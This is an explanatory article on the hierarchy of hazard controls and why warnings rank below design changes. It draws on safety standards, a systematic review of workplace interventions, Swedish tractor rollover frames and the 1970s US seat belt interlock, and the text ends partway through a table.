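# The hierarchy of hazard controls and why warnings rank below design changes

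## The ranking of hazard controls and the reasoning behind it

The hierarchy of hazard controls ranks ways to protect people from a danger, from most to least reliable. The first is removing the danger altogether, followed by replacing it with something milder, building in a barrier against it, changing how people work, and giving them protective gear. Safety professionals developed the ranking for factories and construction sites. Designers of consumer products and weapons now use versions of it too, and several of those versions rank warnings last.

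A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a moving blade or a command that erases data. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation defines it as "a potential source of injury or damage to health", and defines risk as "a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury". A saw blade is a hazard even in an empty workshop, but the risk from it depends on how often hands come near it and how deep the cut would be. A control is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Elimination and substitution remove or replace the hazard itself, while the other controls lower the risk but leave the hazard in place.

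### The five levels

The best-known version in the United States is the five-level *Hierarchy of Controls* from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that researches safety at work. A single job can illustrate all five levels. In *Risk Reduction Strategies*, Jensen (2007) describes a worker who can fall while standing on top of a railway tank car to set up the hose that fills it.

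Elimination removes the hazard. Jensen proposes using tank cars that fill from the bottom, so that nobody has to climb. *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), a worksheet from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), gives the more general solution of doing the work at ground level.

Substitution replaces the hazard with something less dangerous that does the same job, as when a printer switches from solvent-based to plant-based inks. It is hard to apply to falls, because gravity can't be replaced with something weaker. The closest equivalent is a shorter drop, such as a tank car with its filling point two metres up instead of four. Jensen groups substitution with other ways to "moderate" a hazard, including a net under a bridge, which shortens a welder's fall and softens the landing. The net could just as easily count as an engineering control, so the levels are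 less distinct than the usual pyramid diagram suggests.

An engineering control is a built-in barrier or mechanism that protects people without requiring them to remember or decide anything. For the tank car, it would be a loading platform with a guardrail. OSHA also lists interlocks, which block an operation while the system is in an unsafe state. For example, an interlock could keep the pump from starting while the gate in the guardrail is open. According to NIOSH, the best engineering controls are part of the original design, block the hazard at its source, need little action from the user, resist tampering and do not make the work harder. The last two traits are related because people have a reason to remove a guard that slows them down.

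An administrative control is a rule, procedure, training course or instruction, and it works only if people follow it. The employer might train the loaders, allow only some of them to climb, forbid climbing in icy weather, or put up a sign at the ladder.

Personal protective equipment, here a harness clipped to an anchor point, comes last. The worker may still fall, and the harness helps only if it fits, it is undamaged, and the worker remembered to clip it on.

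NIOSH mainly distinguishes the top three levels from the bottom two. Elimination, substitution and engineering controls work "without significant human interaction", whereas the bottom two levels demand continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. An OSHA training sheet, also titled *Hierarchy of Controls*, makes the same distinction, explaining that an engineering control requires a physical change to the workplace, while the levels below it require somebody to do or wear something.

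### From machine guards to Prevention through Design

Machine guards predate the theory of ranking hazard controls. In 1877 Massachusetts passed a factory law that required guards on belts, shafts and gears, according to *A Short History of Private and Public Activities*, a chapter of a 1985 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress. By 1890 fourteen states had factory and workshop inspectors, but they rarely enforced the laws, and many were political appointees without the training to recognise even an obvious danger.

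The National Safety Council, an association with a business-dominated board, began work in 1912 and favoured voluntary standards, training and education, most of which would fall near the bottom of the modern ranking. In the 1920s, a researcher lent support to this approach by concluding that workers' "unsafe acts" caused nearly 90% of injuries, and unsafe conditions only 10%. The Office of Technology Assessment found that other research did not support this ratio, and judged that the belief behind it had hindered engineers from building injury controls into plant and equipment.

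Yet the Texas Department of Insurance's *Reducing hazards with the Hierarchy of Controls* credits the Council with introducing the hierarchy in 1950. Versions with different numbers of levels circulated for decades afterwards. In 1973 William Haddon, an early advocate of a scientific approach to injury, published ten strategies based on treating injury as a transfer of energy. They run from never creating the hazard, through separating it from people by time, distance or a barrier, to repairing the damage afterwards. Jensen compared Haddon's list with later ones and found nothing in it that corresponds to helping people perform safely, the heading under which he puts alarms and warning labels.

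By 1985 the common American version had three parts: contain the hazard at its source, interrupt its path to the worker, and only then protect the worker. OSHA had allowed employers to rely on protective equipment only where engineering controls were not feasible, did not reduce exposure enough, or were not yet in place. Some employers wanted more freedom to choose, and in 1983 OSHA announced that it would reconsider the policy for airborne hazards. The Office of Technology Assessment warned against the change. It concluded that only workplaces with scrupulous supervision, which were rare, got the protection that respirator makers claimed. The equipment was also often poor. When NIOSH bought samples in the mid-1970s, the lenses of 11 of 24 models of one type of protective eyewear splintered or shattered in the impact test, and only 4 of 19 hard hat models passed every test.

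The next change was to address hazards earlier, during design. In *Prevention through Design (PtD)*, Manuele (2008) recalls his early-1990s study of injury investigations. More than 35% of the reports pointed to some inadequacy in the design of the workplace or the work method, but the investigators' proposed corrective actions did not address it. The National Safety Council responded in 1995 with an Institute for Safety through Design, which ran until 2005. In 2007 NIOSH began a national initiative, Prevention through Design, to get designers to deal with hazards while a building, machine or process is still being designed. The Texas Department of Insurance credits this initiative with bringing the hierarchy's present five-level form into focus.

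### Standards and laws that require the order

ISO 45001, the international standard for managing health and safety at work, requires employers who adopt it to work down the same five levels. The 2018 edition still applies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) released a revised draft in June 2026 that expands the clause on eliminating hazards, according to DNV's *Revision ISO 45001*. DNV, a certification company, expects the new edition in the second half of 2027. *Revision of ISO 45001:2027*, from another certifier, SQS, gives April 2027 as the earliest date.

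Machine builders use a shorter version. ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety, sets out a three-step method: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for use, which includes warnings. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition, keeps all three steps, but the revision has stalled. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, a negative vote at the end of 2025 left the 2010 edition as the one available. BSI presented a third draft to the British public in July (*BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery*, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 'Safety of Machinery' Reaches Critical Stage* describes a dispute over the phrase "tolerable risk", which EU machinery law does not recognise, but mentions no dispute over the order of the three steps.

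EU law requires this order. Under Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks by design, then take protective measures against the remaining risks, and then inform users of any risks that are left and any need for training or protective equipment. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it repeals the 2006 Machinery Directive, as a Northern Ireland Assembly note confirms. The directive contains the same order, according to IBF Solutions.

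The European Union's rules on starting a machine are an example. The operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. The rules allow a sound or light signal before start-up only where neither arrangement is applicable, and people must then have time to get out or to stop the machine from starting.

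The regulation also covers machines whose behaviour changes through learning. Their control systems must keep them from acting outside a defined task and movement space, which is an engineering control on the machine's own decisions. Beyond machinery, Article 9 of the EU's AI Act repeats the three steps for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's consolidated text requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", add control measures for risks they cannot eliminate, and supply information and, where appropriate, training. These duties are not yet in force. The Council of the European Union's *Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Machinery will follow a separate route, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the Commission must write equivalent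 requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

### Where warnings stand

All these rankings put design first. They disagree about the lower end, and warnings move around more than any other control.

OSHA's worksheet, which reproduces the NIOSH pyramid, lists warnings among the administrative controls, alongside procedures and training. The University of Notre Dame's *Hierarchy of Controls*, which follows the American standard ANSI Z10, labels that same level "Warnings / Administrative". The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) gives warning devices their own level, as did the earlier *MIL-STD-882C*. For consumer products, Laughery and Wogalter's *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* describes a three-step sequence: design the hazard out, guard against it, and warn about it.

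| Field | Levels, strongest first | Place of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| US workplaces | Elimination; substitution; engineering; administrative; protective equipment | Within the fourth level, above protective equipment |
| US military (MIL-STD-882E) | Eliminate by design; reduce risk by altering the design; engineered features; warning devices; signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Devices fourth, printed signs fifth |
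| Machines (ISO 12100, EU law) | Safe design; protective measures; information for users | Third and last |
| Consumer products | Design; guard; warn | Third and last |

The military standard distinguishes warning devices from printed signs, though in everyday language both are warnings. A warning device, such as a low-altitude alarm, sounds when it detects a dangerous condition. A printed sign is there all the time, whether or not anything is wrong, and people soon stop noticing it. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a guide for defence procurement that draws partly on an Air Force handbook from 2000, includes a rule that, without a specific waiver, a written warning or caution may not be the only measure against a hazard in the two gravest categories.

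Product safety reverses part of the workplace order. Laughery and Wogalter class gloves and goggles as physical guards, which puts them above warnings, while OSHA puts them below. Goggles stop a splinter only if the person wears them, and that depends on the same instructions and habits that a warning depends on. The two rankings seem to differ mainly because Laughery and Wogalter give more weight to the physical barrier, and OSHA to the need for people to use it.

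Laughery and Wogalter also recognise what they call procedural guards, which arrange a task so that a person cannot reach the hazard by the ordinary route. A punch press that runs only while the operator holds down two switches, one with each hand, keeps both hands out from under the piston. Prescriptions are another example, since a patient cannot get the drug without one. Today's designers would call this a forcing function, a design that prevents the next step until some condition is met.

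A confirmation prompt, which holds an action until a person approves it, is hard to place on any of these lists. It blocks the action as a guard does, but the person who reads it decides whether to lift the block, and that is often the same person who requested the action a second earlier. A prescription requirement, by contrast, leaves the decision to someone with training the patient lacks. A prompt that anyone can clear with a keystroke is therefore closer to a warning than its mechanism suggests.

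### Why a warning ranks below a guard

Wogalter's communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model describes how warnings work and how they fail. A source, such as a manufacturer, sends a message through a channel, such as a label or a siren. The recipient must notice the message, attend to it long enough to take it in, understand it, believe that it is true and applies to them, feel motivated enough to comply, and then act. A failure at any stage ends the process. Later stages also affect earlier ones. Someone who already believes a ladder is safe has little reason to read its label, and someone who has heard an alarm many times without consequence may stop noticing it, an effect psychologists call habituation. Visual Expert, a human-factors consultancy, concludes that warnings are least effective where people perceive no risk, which is where people need them most.

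An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, shows how quickly the losses add up. Reduce the model to four steps: the person notices the warning, understands it, believes it and acts on it. Suppose that each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the steps before it succeeded. The chance that the warning does its job is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

About one encounter in three ends without the safe action, even though each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time. Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent. A sign so large that everybody notices it would raise the total only to 0.9³, or 73%. To reach 95% overall, every step would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time. If half of the people who understand the warning do not believe it, the total falls to about 36%, however clear the wording.

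A guardrail also depends on a chain of steps. Somebody must design it properly, install it, maintain it and leave it in place. But a few people complete most of these steps in advance, with time to check one another's work, whereas every step in a warning's chain must succeed again each time anyone encounters the hazard, usually while that person is busy with something else. Once in place, engineering controls "work day after day with minimum routine intervention", as the Office of Technology Assessment put it.

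This argument compares types of control, so a good alarm may still protect better than a flimsy rail. Only workplace trials can show how far the order holds on average. Warnings can also add protection to a design change. If a guard fails in 2% of encounters, and the warning from the calculation above still works in 66% of those failures, both fail together in about 0.7% of encounters, roughly a third of the rate for the guard alone. Laughery and Wogalter, who give the example of a danger sign on a fence around a power station, argue that a warning should complement a safer design rather than replace it.

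Laughery and Wogalter describe a turkey fryer whose manufacturer relied on a warning instead of a safer design. A large pot of hot oil sits on a tall, three-legged stand, which a passing child or dog can knock over. The manual warns that the oil can cause severe burns and advises the owner to keep children and pets away. In effect, the owner has to guard the fryer, which the manufacturer could have made much less necessary with a fourth leg, shorter legs or a ring around the base. Laughery and Wogalter think such changes would add a modest cost at most.

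Reclining car seats are a harder case. If a passenger reclines the front seat so far that the shoulder belt no longer touches the chest, the belt becomes ineffective in a crash. Virtually all manufacturers address this with a warning in the owner's manual. Studies that Laughery and Wogalter cite found that most people do not know of the hazard, though they understand it readily once somebody points it out. In the model's terms, the warning fails at the first step because people never see it. A seat that cannot recline so far would remove the problem, but manufacturers object that customers want the feature and that a tired driver should be able to pull over and lie back. An interlock that let the seat recline only with the engine off, and kept the car from driving away until the seat was upright again, would meet the second objection but not the first. Strong controls are limited by what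 customers will accept, and an ignition interlock for seat belts had already met customer resistance in the United States in the 1970s.

### Side effects and cost

Human reliability explains part of the order, but substitution ranks below elimination because a substitute can bring its own hazard. Hairspray makers once used chlorofluorocarbons as the carrier in their cans, which the United States and some other countries banned because these gases damage the ozone layer. Laughery and Wogalter point out that the ban reduced the hazard to the environment but increased the hazard to users, since common replacements can catch fire. NIOSH therefore advises employers to compare the new risks with the old ones and to check how a substitute will combine with other substances in the workplace. Some substitutions work well, such as using steel shot instead of sand in abrasive blasting, which spares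 workers the silica dust that causes the lung disease silicosis.

The lower levels also put more of the burden on the worker. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that most respirators are uncomfortable, make breathing harder and get in the way of conversation. A ventilation hood causes none of these problems.

The cost of a control depends on when it is introduced. A railway about to order tank cars can specify bottom loading for little extra money, while one that already owns a top-loading fleet would have to replace or rebuild it. According to NIOSH, elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options during development and the hardest to fit into an existing process. Engineering controls tend to cost more at the start than rules or protective gear but less to run, especially where they protect many people. NIOSH's *Prevention through Design Process* attributes the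 saving to fewer supplies and less upkeep of safety programmes, but leaves the calculation to each employer.

The same reasoning explains why weak controls are so common. Signs and training sessions are the quickest controls to add once a plant is running, and NIOSH observes that employers often use administrative controls and protective equipment in existing processes where hazards are not well controlled.

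Another reason designers sometimes can't eliminate a hazard is that the property that makes a product dangerous also makes it useful. Jensen's examples include dynamite, cars and the teeth of a saw. Removing the teeth would make the saw safe, but it would no longer cut.

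## What workplace studies found about the ranking

Critics of the hierarchy object that safety experts agreed on its order without measuring it. Ralph Barnett, an early proponent of the ranking, wrote in 1985 that it was "born out of consensus" and was not a scientific law, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"*. In 2020 he published a study of 66 publications since 1952. He found 21 versions of the hierarchy in them and concluded that such rankings generally lack a scientific foundation. Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, in *What is a safety 'control'?* (2026), also find that the order rests more on professional consensus than on empirical evidence. NIOSH, however, presents it as an order of "general effectiveness", a claim that researchers can test against injury figures.

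### How the Campbell review compared interventions

Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) carried out the broadest test so far in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes reviews of evidence on social policy. They screened about 60,000 references from the literature up to July 2015 and included 100 studies, which evaluated 120 interventions. They counted only accidents, meaning sudden events that injure someone. They excluded slow harms, such as deafness from years of noise or lung disease from dust, although the hierarchy developed in industrial hygiene, where these are the main concern.

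In their review, Dyreborg and colleagues sorted interventions by what each one tried to change, rather than by the five levels. Some aimed to change individuals' attitudes through campaigns and lessons, their behaviour through skills training and coaching, or their physical fitness. Others aimed at a whole group or organisation. These included laws, inspections, financial incentives, administrative controls, engineering controls and efforts to improve the safety climate (workers' shared sense of how much priority safety gets over goals such as output). Programmes that mixed several of these formed a separate category.

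Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials. Another 30 compared the change in one workplace with the change in a similar one that carried on as before, and 54 tracked injuries over at least three points in time. The reviewers expressed most results as odds ratios. The odds of injury are the chance of being injured divided by the chance of escaping injury, and the odds ratio divides the odds with the intervention by the odds without it. Suppose that 4 in 100 workers are normally hurt in a year, and that a new guard cuts this to 2 in 100. The odds ratio is then

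(2/98) ÷ (4/96) ≈ 0.49.

When injuries are rare, as here, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so 0.49 means roughly half as many injuries. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value above 1 means more injuries. Each estimate comes with a 95% interval, a range of values compatible with the data. If the range includes 1, the data are compatible with the intervention having had no effect.

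The reviewers pooled results only from randomised or controlled studies with the same type of intervention, the same kind of outcome and a similar length of follow-up. The pooled figure is a weighted average that gives more precise studies more weight, and the method allows the true effect to differ between workplaces. Where results varied too widely to pool, the reviewers described each study separately.

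### Engineering controls, training and inspections

These are the main results for injuries in Dyreborg and colleagues:

| Intervention | Follow-up | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) | Pooled |
| Engineering controls | Over 3 years | 0.27 (0.14–0.52) | One study, logging |
| Teaching and education | Up to 1 year | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) | Pooled |
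| Skills training | 1–3 years | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) | One study, drivers |
| Safety campaign | 1–3 years | 1.39 (0.96–2.01) | One study, drivers |
| Safety climate | Up to 1 year | 0.25 (0.11–0.58) | One study, minor injuries |
| Physical training | Up to 1 year | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) | Pooled |
| Legislation | Over 3 years | From 0.52 (0.31–0.87) to 1.05 (0.87–1.27) | Separate studies |
| Enforcement | Up to 1 year | 0.86 (0.77–0.95) | One study |
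| Enforcement | 1–3 years | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | Pooled |
| Several types combined | Up to 1 year | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) | Pooled |

The findings broadly fit the hierarchy. Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches and that training alone has little effect. They add that workers still need training.

The pooled figure of 0.28 is less reliable than it looks. It appears to rest on two studies, since combining them by the review's method reproduces it. One tested a safer bin for used needles and blades in health care, with an odds ratio of 0.18 (0.11–0.29). The other gave young, inexperienced workers a safer box cutter, with an odds ratio of 0.51 (0.19–1.37). The bin figure counts only injuries connected with bins; for all injuries from sharp instruments, the odds ratio was 0.85 (0.74–0.99). Using that figure instead would raise the pooled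 result to about 0.84. Both figures are legitimate. A better bin can prevent only injuries at the bin, and it worked very well there, but a hospital that bought it would still have most of its needle injuries.

The same issue affects the comparison between engineering and training. Engineering studies tend to count the specific injury that the device should prevent, whereas 44% of all the studies counted every kind of work injury, including many the intervention could not have prevented. Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that counting every injury can hide a real effect. Some of the gap between engineering and training may therefore come from what researchers counted.

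Some lower-level controls also worked well. At Televerket, a Swedish telephone company, Gregersen tested four ways to reduce drivers' accidents. A campaign of films, pamphlets and talks had no benefit. Practical driver training cut accidents, as did three one-hour group discussions about road safety (0.53, 0.36–0.77) and a bonus paid to each working group and reduced for every accident (0.72, 0.53–0.96). The bonus gave drivers a reason to hide small accidents, and the company had promised to follow up on ideas from the discussions, so drivers in those groups may also have benefited from changes the company made. In Norway, Bull followed a metalworking site that made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers after two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and stayed low for ten years. Protective equipment is at the bottom of the hierarchy, but management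 gave these workers little choice about wearing it.

Some of the engineering group's good results come from protective equipment. The reviewers count double surgical gloves and a new uniform for New York firefighters as engineering controls, though both would be protective equipment on NIOSH's list. Double gloves reduced the odds of a perforated barrier (odds ratio 0.33, 0.21–0.51). The uniform reduced leg burns (ratio 0.36, 0.34–0.39), but head burns, which it could not affect, fell by 40% over the same period, so the fires had probably become less dangerous for the crews. The group also includes elimination and substitution, which the reviewers think future work should separate. The review therefore can't show whether the top three levels are in the right order.

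The effect of a law depended on what it required. A US law that made hospitals adopt safer needles was followed by a clear drop in needle injuries (0.68, 0.66–0.70). A rule that required training for surface miners produced no consistent improvement. A rule on isolating machines from their power supply during maintenance showed no effect on deaths (1.05, 0.87–1.27), possibly because few employers complied. Inspections had small effects, which were larger when inspectors issued penalties or citations. The only randomised trial of enforcement, in Ontario, found no effect (0.99, 0.90–1.09). The review gives two different pooled figures for follow-up beyond three years, 0.77 and 0.96, so the long-term effect of enforcement is unclear. But even a 5% reduction across a whole country's workforce can prevent many injuries.

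### Two controls for the same hazard

Most of these comparisons involve different hazards. If a new needle bin in a hospital and a lecture to motorcycle taxi riders in Nigeria have different results, the setting may explain the difference as much as the type of control does. An employer using the hierarchy wants to know which of two controls works better against the same hazard, but only five of the controlled evaluations compared an intervention with an alternative, while 46 compared it with whatever the workplace was already doing. A few studies in the review still allow a rough comparison.

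The clearest evidence comes from logging in West Virginia. Bell studied companies that replaced much of their chainsaw work with feller-bunchers, machines that cut trees while the operator sits in a cab. Their odds of injury fell to 0.27 times those in the rest of the industry. Bell and Grushecky evaluated a safety initiative for loggers in the same state, which offered eight hours of training to company representatives, site visits and incentives. It had no detectable effect on injuries (odds ratio 1.00, 0.44–2.27). The feller-buncher study was not randomized, and companies able to afford the machines may have been safer in other ways, but the difference is large.

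Other pairs are less clear. The box cutter study also tested training in how to use a cutter. The training gave 0.91 (0.39–2.12) and the new tool 0.51, but the intervals overlap so much that the two could be equally effective. In a randomised trial of hospital wards by van der Molen and colleagues, safer needles gave 0.72 (0.29–1.83) and a one-hour interactive presentation gave 0.45 (0.15–1.31). This reverses the hierarchy's order, although either measure may have had no effect. Lipscomb and colleagues tracked the spread of a safer nail gun trigger and of training in nail gun use among residential construction workers. Injuries per hour of tool use fell by 43% over four years, and in each year the trigger did more than the training to reduce injuries across the workforce.

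These pairs tend to support the hierarchy, but only the logging result is strong. Dyreborg and colleagues rated 32% of the 120 evaluations as high quality and 42% as low. In a paper mill that rebuilt a production line, for example, accidents fell by more than half (0.44, 0.26–0.74), but the line had started with about six times as many accidents as the unit used for comparison. A unit with an unusually bad record often improves without any intervention, an effect called regression to the mean.

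The review calls evidence "strong" when at least three high-quality studies point in the same direction, even if some of them can't rule out zero effect. Its strong evidence for engineering controls in the first year comes from the needle bin, box cutter and ward studies, and only the needle bin study has an interval that excludes 1. There were also too few comparable studies to test for publication bias, the tendency for successful trials to be published more often than failures, so the review may be missing trials of safety devices that made no difference.

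The review's coverage is also limited. One intervention in six concerned needle injuries, and no study tested an engineering control on its own in construction. There were two evaluations of administrative controls. The review has no category for warning signs or alarms. The nearest equivalent is safety campaigns, which had only two studies, too few for the reviewers to draw a conclusion. The review therefore supports changing equipment over relying on training, but it provides almost no evidence about warnings.

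Raheemy and colleagues published a review four years later, but it does not settle the matter because it examined how researchers define, classify and assess controls and did not pool injury rates. Their complaint that the ranking came from consensus is compatible with Dyreborg's results, since a consensus can be roughly right. They also point out that no validated framework exists for judging whether a given control is adequate.

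### Controls that need no decision to use them

The most useful distinction in the Campbell review is between engineered changes that protect workers automatically, which Dyreborg and colleagues call passive, and those that require a "decision-to-use", which they call active. This distinction does not follow the levels of the hierarchy. Replacing every old needle in a hospital with one that retracts is a passive control, while putting a lifting machine in the corridor is an active one because a nurse in a hurry can still lift the patient by hand.

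Three hospitals introduced safer equipment, and needle injuries fell least at the one that kept the old devices within reach. In the studies by Smollen and by Whitby and colleagues, the hospitals trained their staff and then removed the old devices. Injuries fell to 0.20 (0.07–0.55) and 0.49 (0.43–0.56) of their earlier rates, respectively. Reddy and Emery studied an 800-bed hospital in Texas that introduced safety syringes and needle-free drips but let staff go on using the old devices. The rate there fell only to 0.78 (0.65–0.93) of its earlier level.

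Removing the old stock ensures that workers pick up the new device, but they may still have to operate its safety feature. Rogues and colleagues evaluated a blood-sampling needle with a sheath that the user had to trigger after drawing blood. With the old devices removed, injuries fell to 0.62 (0.51–0.75). Prunet and colleagues compared catheters with an automatic safety mechanism, catheters with a mechanism the user had to activate, and ordinary catheters. The automatic catheters protected best against blood splashes, but the reviewers could not calculate the size of the advantage from the published data.

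Lifting equipment may not reduce injuries if its use remains optional. Schoenfisch and colleagues studied two hospitals that introduced mobile lifts along with a policy of minimal manual lifting. Injuries from handling patients fell at one hospital and did not change at the other (1.01, 0.79–1.29). Few staff had adopted the lifts. The drop at the first hospital looked more like a drop in reporting than in injuries, because a new policy charged each clinical unit for its own injuries.

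Dyreborg and colleagues found a strong pooled effect of 0.31 (0.24–0.42) for passive controls in the randomised and controlled studies, but they give no matching figure for active ones. In the studies that tracked injuries over time, the estimates were almost the same, at 0.58 (0.46–0.71) for passive controls and 0.55 (0.30–1.01) for active ones. The active estimate is slightly lower and less certain, so these results do not support the reviewers' view of them as a sign that passive controls work better. The review also classified controls inconsistently. It describes ceiling lifts in care homes in one passage as a control that works independently of behaviour, and in another as one that staff must choose to use. The case for the distinction therefore rests on the needle and catheter studies, where the devices were similar and the main difference was how much the user had to do.

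Research on fatal accidents has produced a similar idea. Hallowell defines a "direct control" as one that targets a high-energy hazard, prevents serious injury when properly installed, verified and used, and keeps working when somebody makes an unintentional mistake. Raheemy and colleagues, including Hallowell, consider this a promising basis for judging controls. However, the definition, whose examples include seat belts, assumes that people use the control, so it does not address a worker who never puts on a harness.

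A machine guard's place in the hierarchy depends partly on whether anyone can leave it off. A fixed guard protects even a worker who has forgotten about it, while a removable guard of the same strength protects only if someone puts it back after each cleaning, so it relies on memory and habit as an administrative control does.

### Rollover frames on Swedish tractors

Tractors provide a long-run example. A tractor that tips over on a slope can crush its driver. A rollover protective structure (a roll bar, frame or reinforced cab) absorbs the impact with the ground and preserves a space around the seat where the driver can survive, though it does not stop the tractor from overturning. The structure works without any action by the driver, although a seat belt helps keep the driver inside the protected space.

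Overturning tractors injured a growing number of Swedish farmers after 1945. *Mitigation of Personal Injuries Caused by Overturning of Farming Tractors* (Springfeldt and Thorson) reports that rules requiring a protective frame or crushproof cab on new tractors took effect in 1959 and 1970, and supplementary rules for old tractors followed in 1965 and 1983. Without the rules for old tractors, farmers would have kept driving unprotected machines until the machines wore out. *Successful prevention of tractor accidents in Sweden* (Thorson and Springfeldt, 1999) reports that from 1957–60 to 1986–90, the share of tractors with a frame rose from 6% to 93% and rollover deaths fell from 15 to 0.1 per 100,000 tractors.

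Springfeldt, Thorson and Lee used a longer starting period, 1957–64, and found a fall from 12 to 0.2 deaths per 100,000 tractors. The number of tractors rose by 275% in the meantime, but this can explain only a small part of the fall. A farmer who buys a second tractor can't drive both at once, so deaths per tractor would fall even if farming became no safer. However, the rate fell by a factor of 60 while the number of tractors grew by a factor of 3.75, so the number of deaths must have fallen by a factor of about 16.

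The improvement per farmer is smaller but still large. Springfeldt and Thorson give 12 deaths per 100,000 farmers in 1961 and 1 in 1981, a fall of 92%. CDC, the US public health agency, cites a reduction of the same size and judges that the rules on frames probably contributed substantially, but it says that more stable tractors, better operating techniques, other safety precautions and better medical care may also have contributed.

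Between the same two years, all injuries from overturning fell from 20 to 7 per 100,000 farmers, a drop about as large as the one in deaths. If better medical care had been the main cause, many people who would once have died would have survived with injuries, and the total would have stayed near 20. Either fewer tractors overturned or more drivers came through unhurt, but these figures don't show which. Sweden had no comparison group of farmers without the rules, so the exact share of the reduction due to the frames is uncertain. But it is hard to explain such a large reduction without them, given that coverage rose from 6% to 93%.

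Folding rollover frames depend on a decision by the driver that fixed frames do not require. *Improving Tractor Safety* describes roll bars that fold down so that a tractor can pass under low trees in orchards and vineyards, or work inside greenhouses and poultry buildings. They also make a tractor easier to transport and store, and they cost less than a cab. The driver has to raise the bar again before driving on open ground, because there is no time to do so once the tractor starts to overturn. According to *Machinery Safety and Ergonomics*, most rollover deaths happen when the frame is missing or disabled, for instance when it has been left folded. In Italy, overturning in the field accounted for about three-quarters of tractor deaths between 2010 and 2018. Banning folding frames would not be a simple remedy, because a tractor with a fixed frame may not fit between the trees.

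## Seat belts: a buzzer, an ignition interlock and its repeal

A seat belt, like a folding roll bar, protects people only if they use it. In the early 1970s the US government tried to make drivers buckle up, first with a buzzer and then with a device that kept the engine from starting until they did. Drivers wore belts far more often with the device than with the buzzer, but Congress abolished the requirement for it after little more than a year.

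### Interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts

The second device was a forcing function, like the two switches on a punch press. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman describes three forms that safety engineers use. An interlock makes operations happen in the right order. A microwave oven cuts its power as soon as the door opens, and a car with an automatic gearbox stays in Park until the driver presses the brake. A lock-in keeps an operation going to prevent someone from stopping it too early. For example, a word processor stays open until the user saves the document or chooses not to. A lockout keeps people out of a dangerous place or prevents an event. In many American public buildings, a gate on the ground-floor stairs stops people fleeing a fire from continuing into the basement, where the fire could trap them.

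The word processor's lock-in is also a confirmation prompt, and Norman relies on it. He no longer saves his work before exiting, because he knows the prompt will offer to do it. The prompt works well partly because the safe action, saving, takes one click, and partly because hardly anyone wants to lose a document.

Norman warns that many people deliberately disable forcing functions that get in their way. Some machines run only while the operator holds down a spring-loaded switch or pedal, so they stop if the operator collapses. Operators have tied down the switch or put a weight on the pedal, and designers have responded with switches that need medium pressure or repeated presses. Norman admires the stair gate because it makes people realise they are leaving the ground floor without annoying them so much that they prop it open.

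Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who worked with Toyota, promoted a similar idea in Japanese manufacturing called mistake-proofing (*poka-yoke*), the use of simple devices that catch an error before it becomes a defect. Some stop the machine when a part is missing or in the wrong position. Others light a lamp or sound a buzzer and leave the response to the worker. Shingo ranked those that stop the machine higher, because a worker can miss a signal and go on producing faulty parts.

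### From buzzer to interlock

A federal standard of the late 1960s required belts in all new American cars, but only 12 to 15% of people wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety rules for cars, so preferred air bags and other "passive" restraints that need no action from the driver. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a study Congress requested from the US National Academies, describes what the agency did instead.

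From 1 January 1972, new cars needed either passive restraints or a seat belt warning. If someone put the car in gear while the driver or the outer front passenger was unbelted, a light had to flash and a buzzer had to sound for at least a minute. Nearly all manufacturers chose the warning. Drivers soon learned to silence it permanently by knotting the belt so that it could not retract, or by buckling it and tucking it behind the seat. This worked because the sensor detected only whether the belt was buckled or pulled out.

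When passive restraints fell behind schedule, NHTSA required an ignition interlock as a stopgap from 15 August 1973, in time for the 1974 models. The engine would start only if the people in the front seats had latched their belts, or pulled them out more than four inches, after sitting down. A knotted or permanently fastened belt therefore no longer defeated the system. If somebody unbuckled during the trip, the car kept going and a buzzer sounded.

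NHTSA had little evidence that the interlock would do better than the buzzer. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that the agency had funded beforehand, which compared belt use in rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no device, on about 50% in cars with either of two buzzer systems, and on 56% in cars with a buzzer and an interlock. The difference between the buzzers and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in a car of their own.

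An earlier study of privately owned cars by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found no significant effect from the buzzer. The Transportation Research Board attributes the contrast partly to tampering, since people are less likely to disable a device in someone else's car. This matters for later trials, most of which also used borrowed cars.

### Belt use on the road

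After the 1974 models went on sale, the researcher Robertson compared belt use at 138 sites in and around six cities, from Baltimore to Los Angeles. The figures are for drivers who wore a lap belt, with or without a shoulder belt.

| Model year | Device | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|---|
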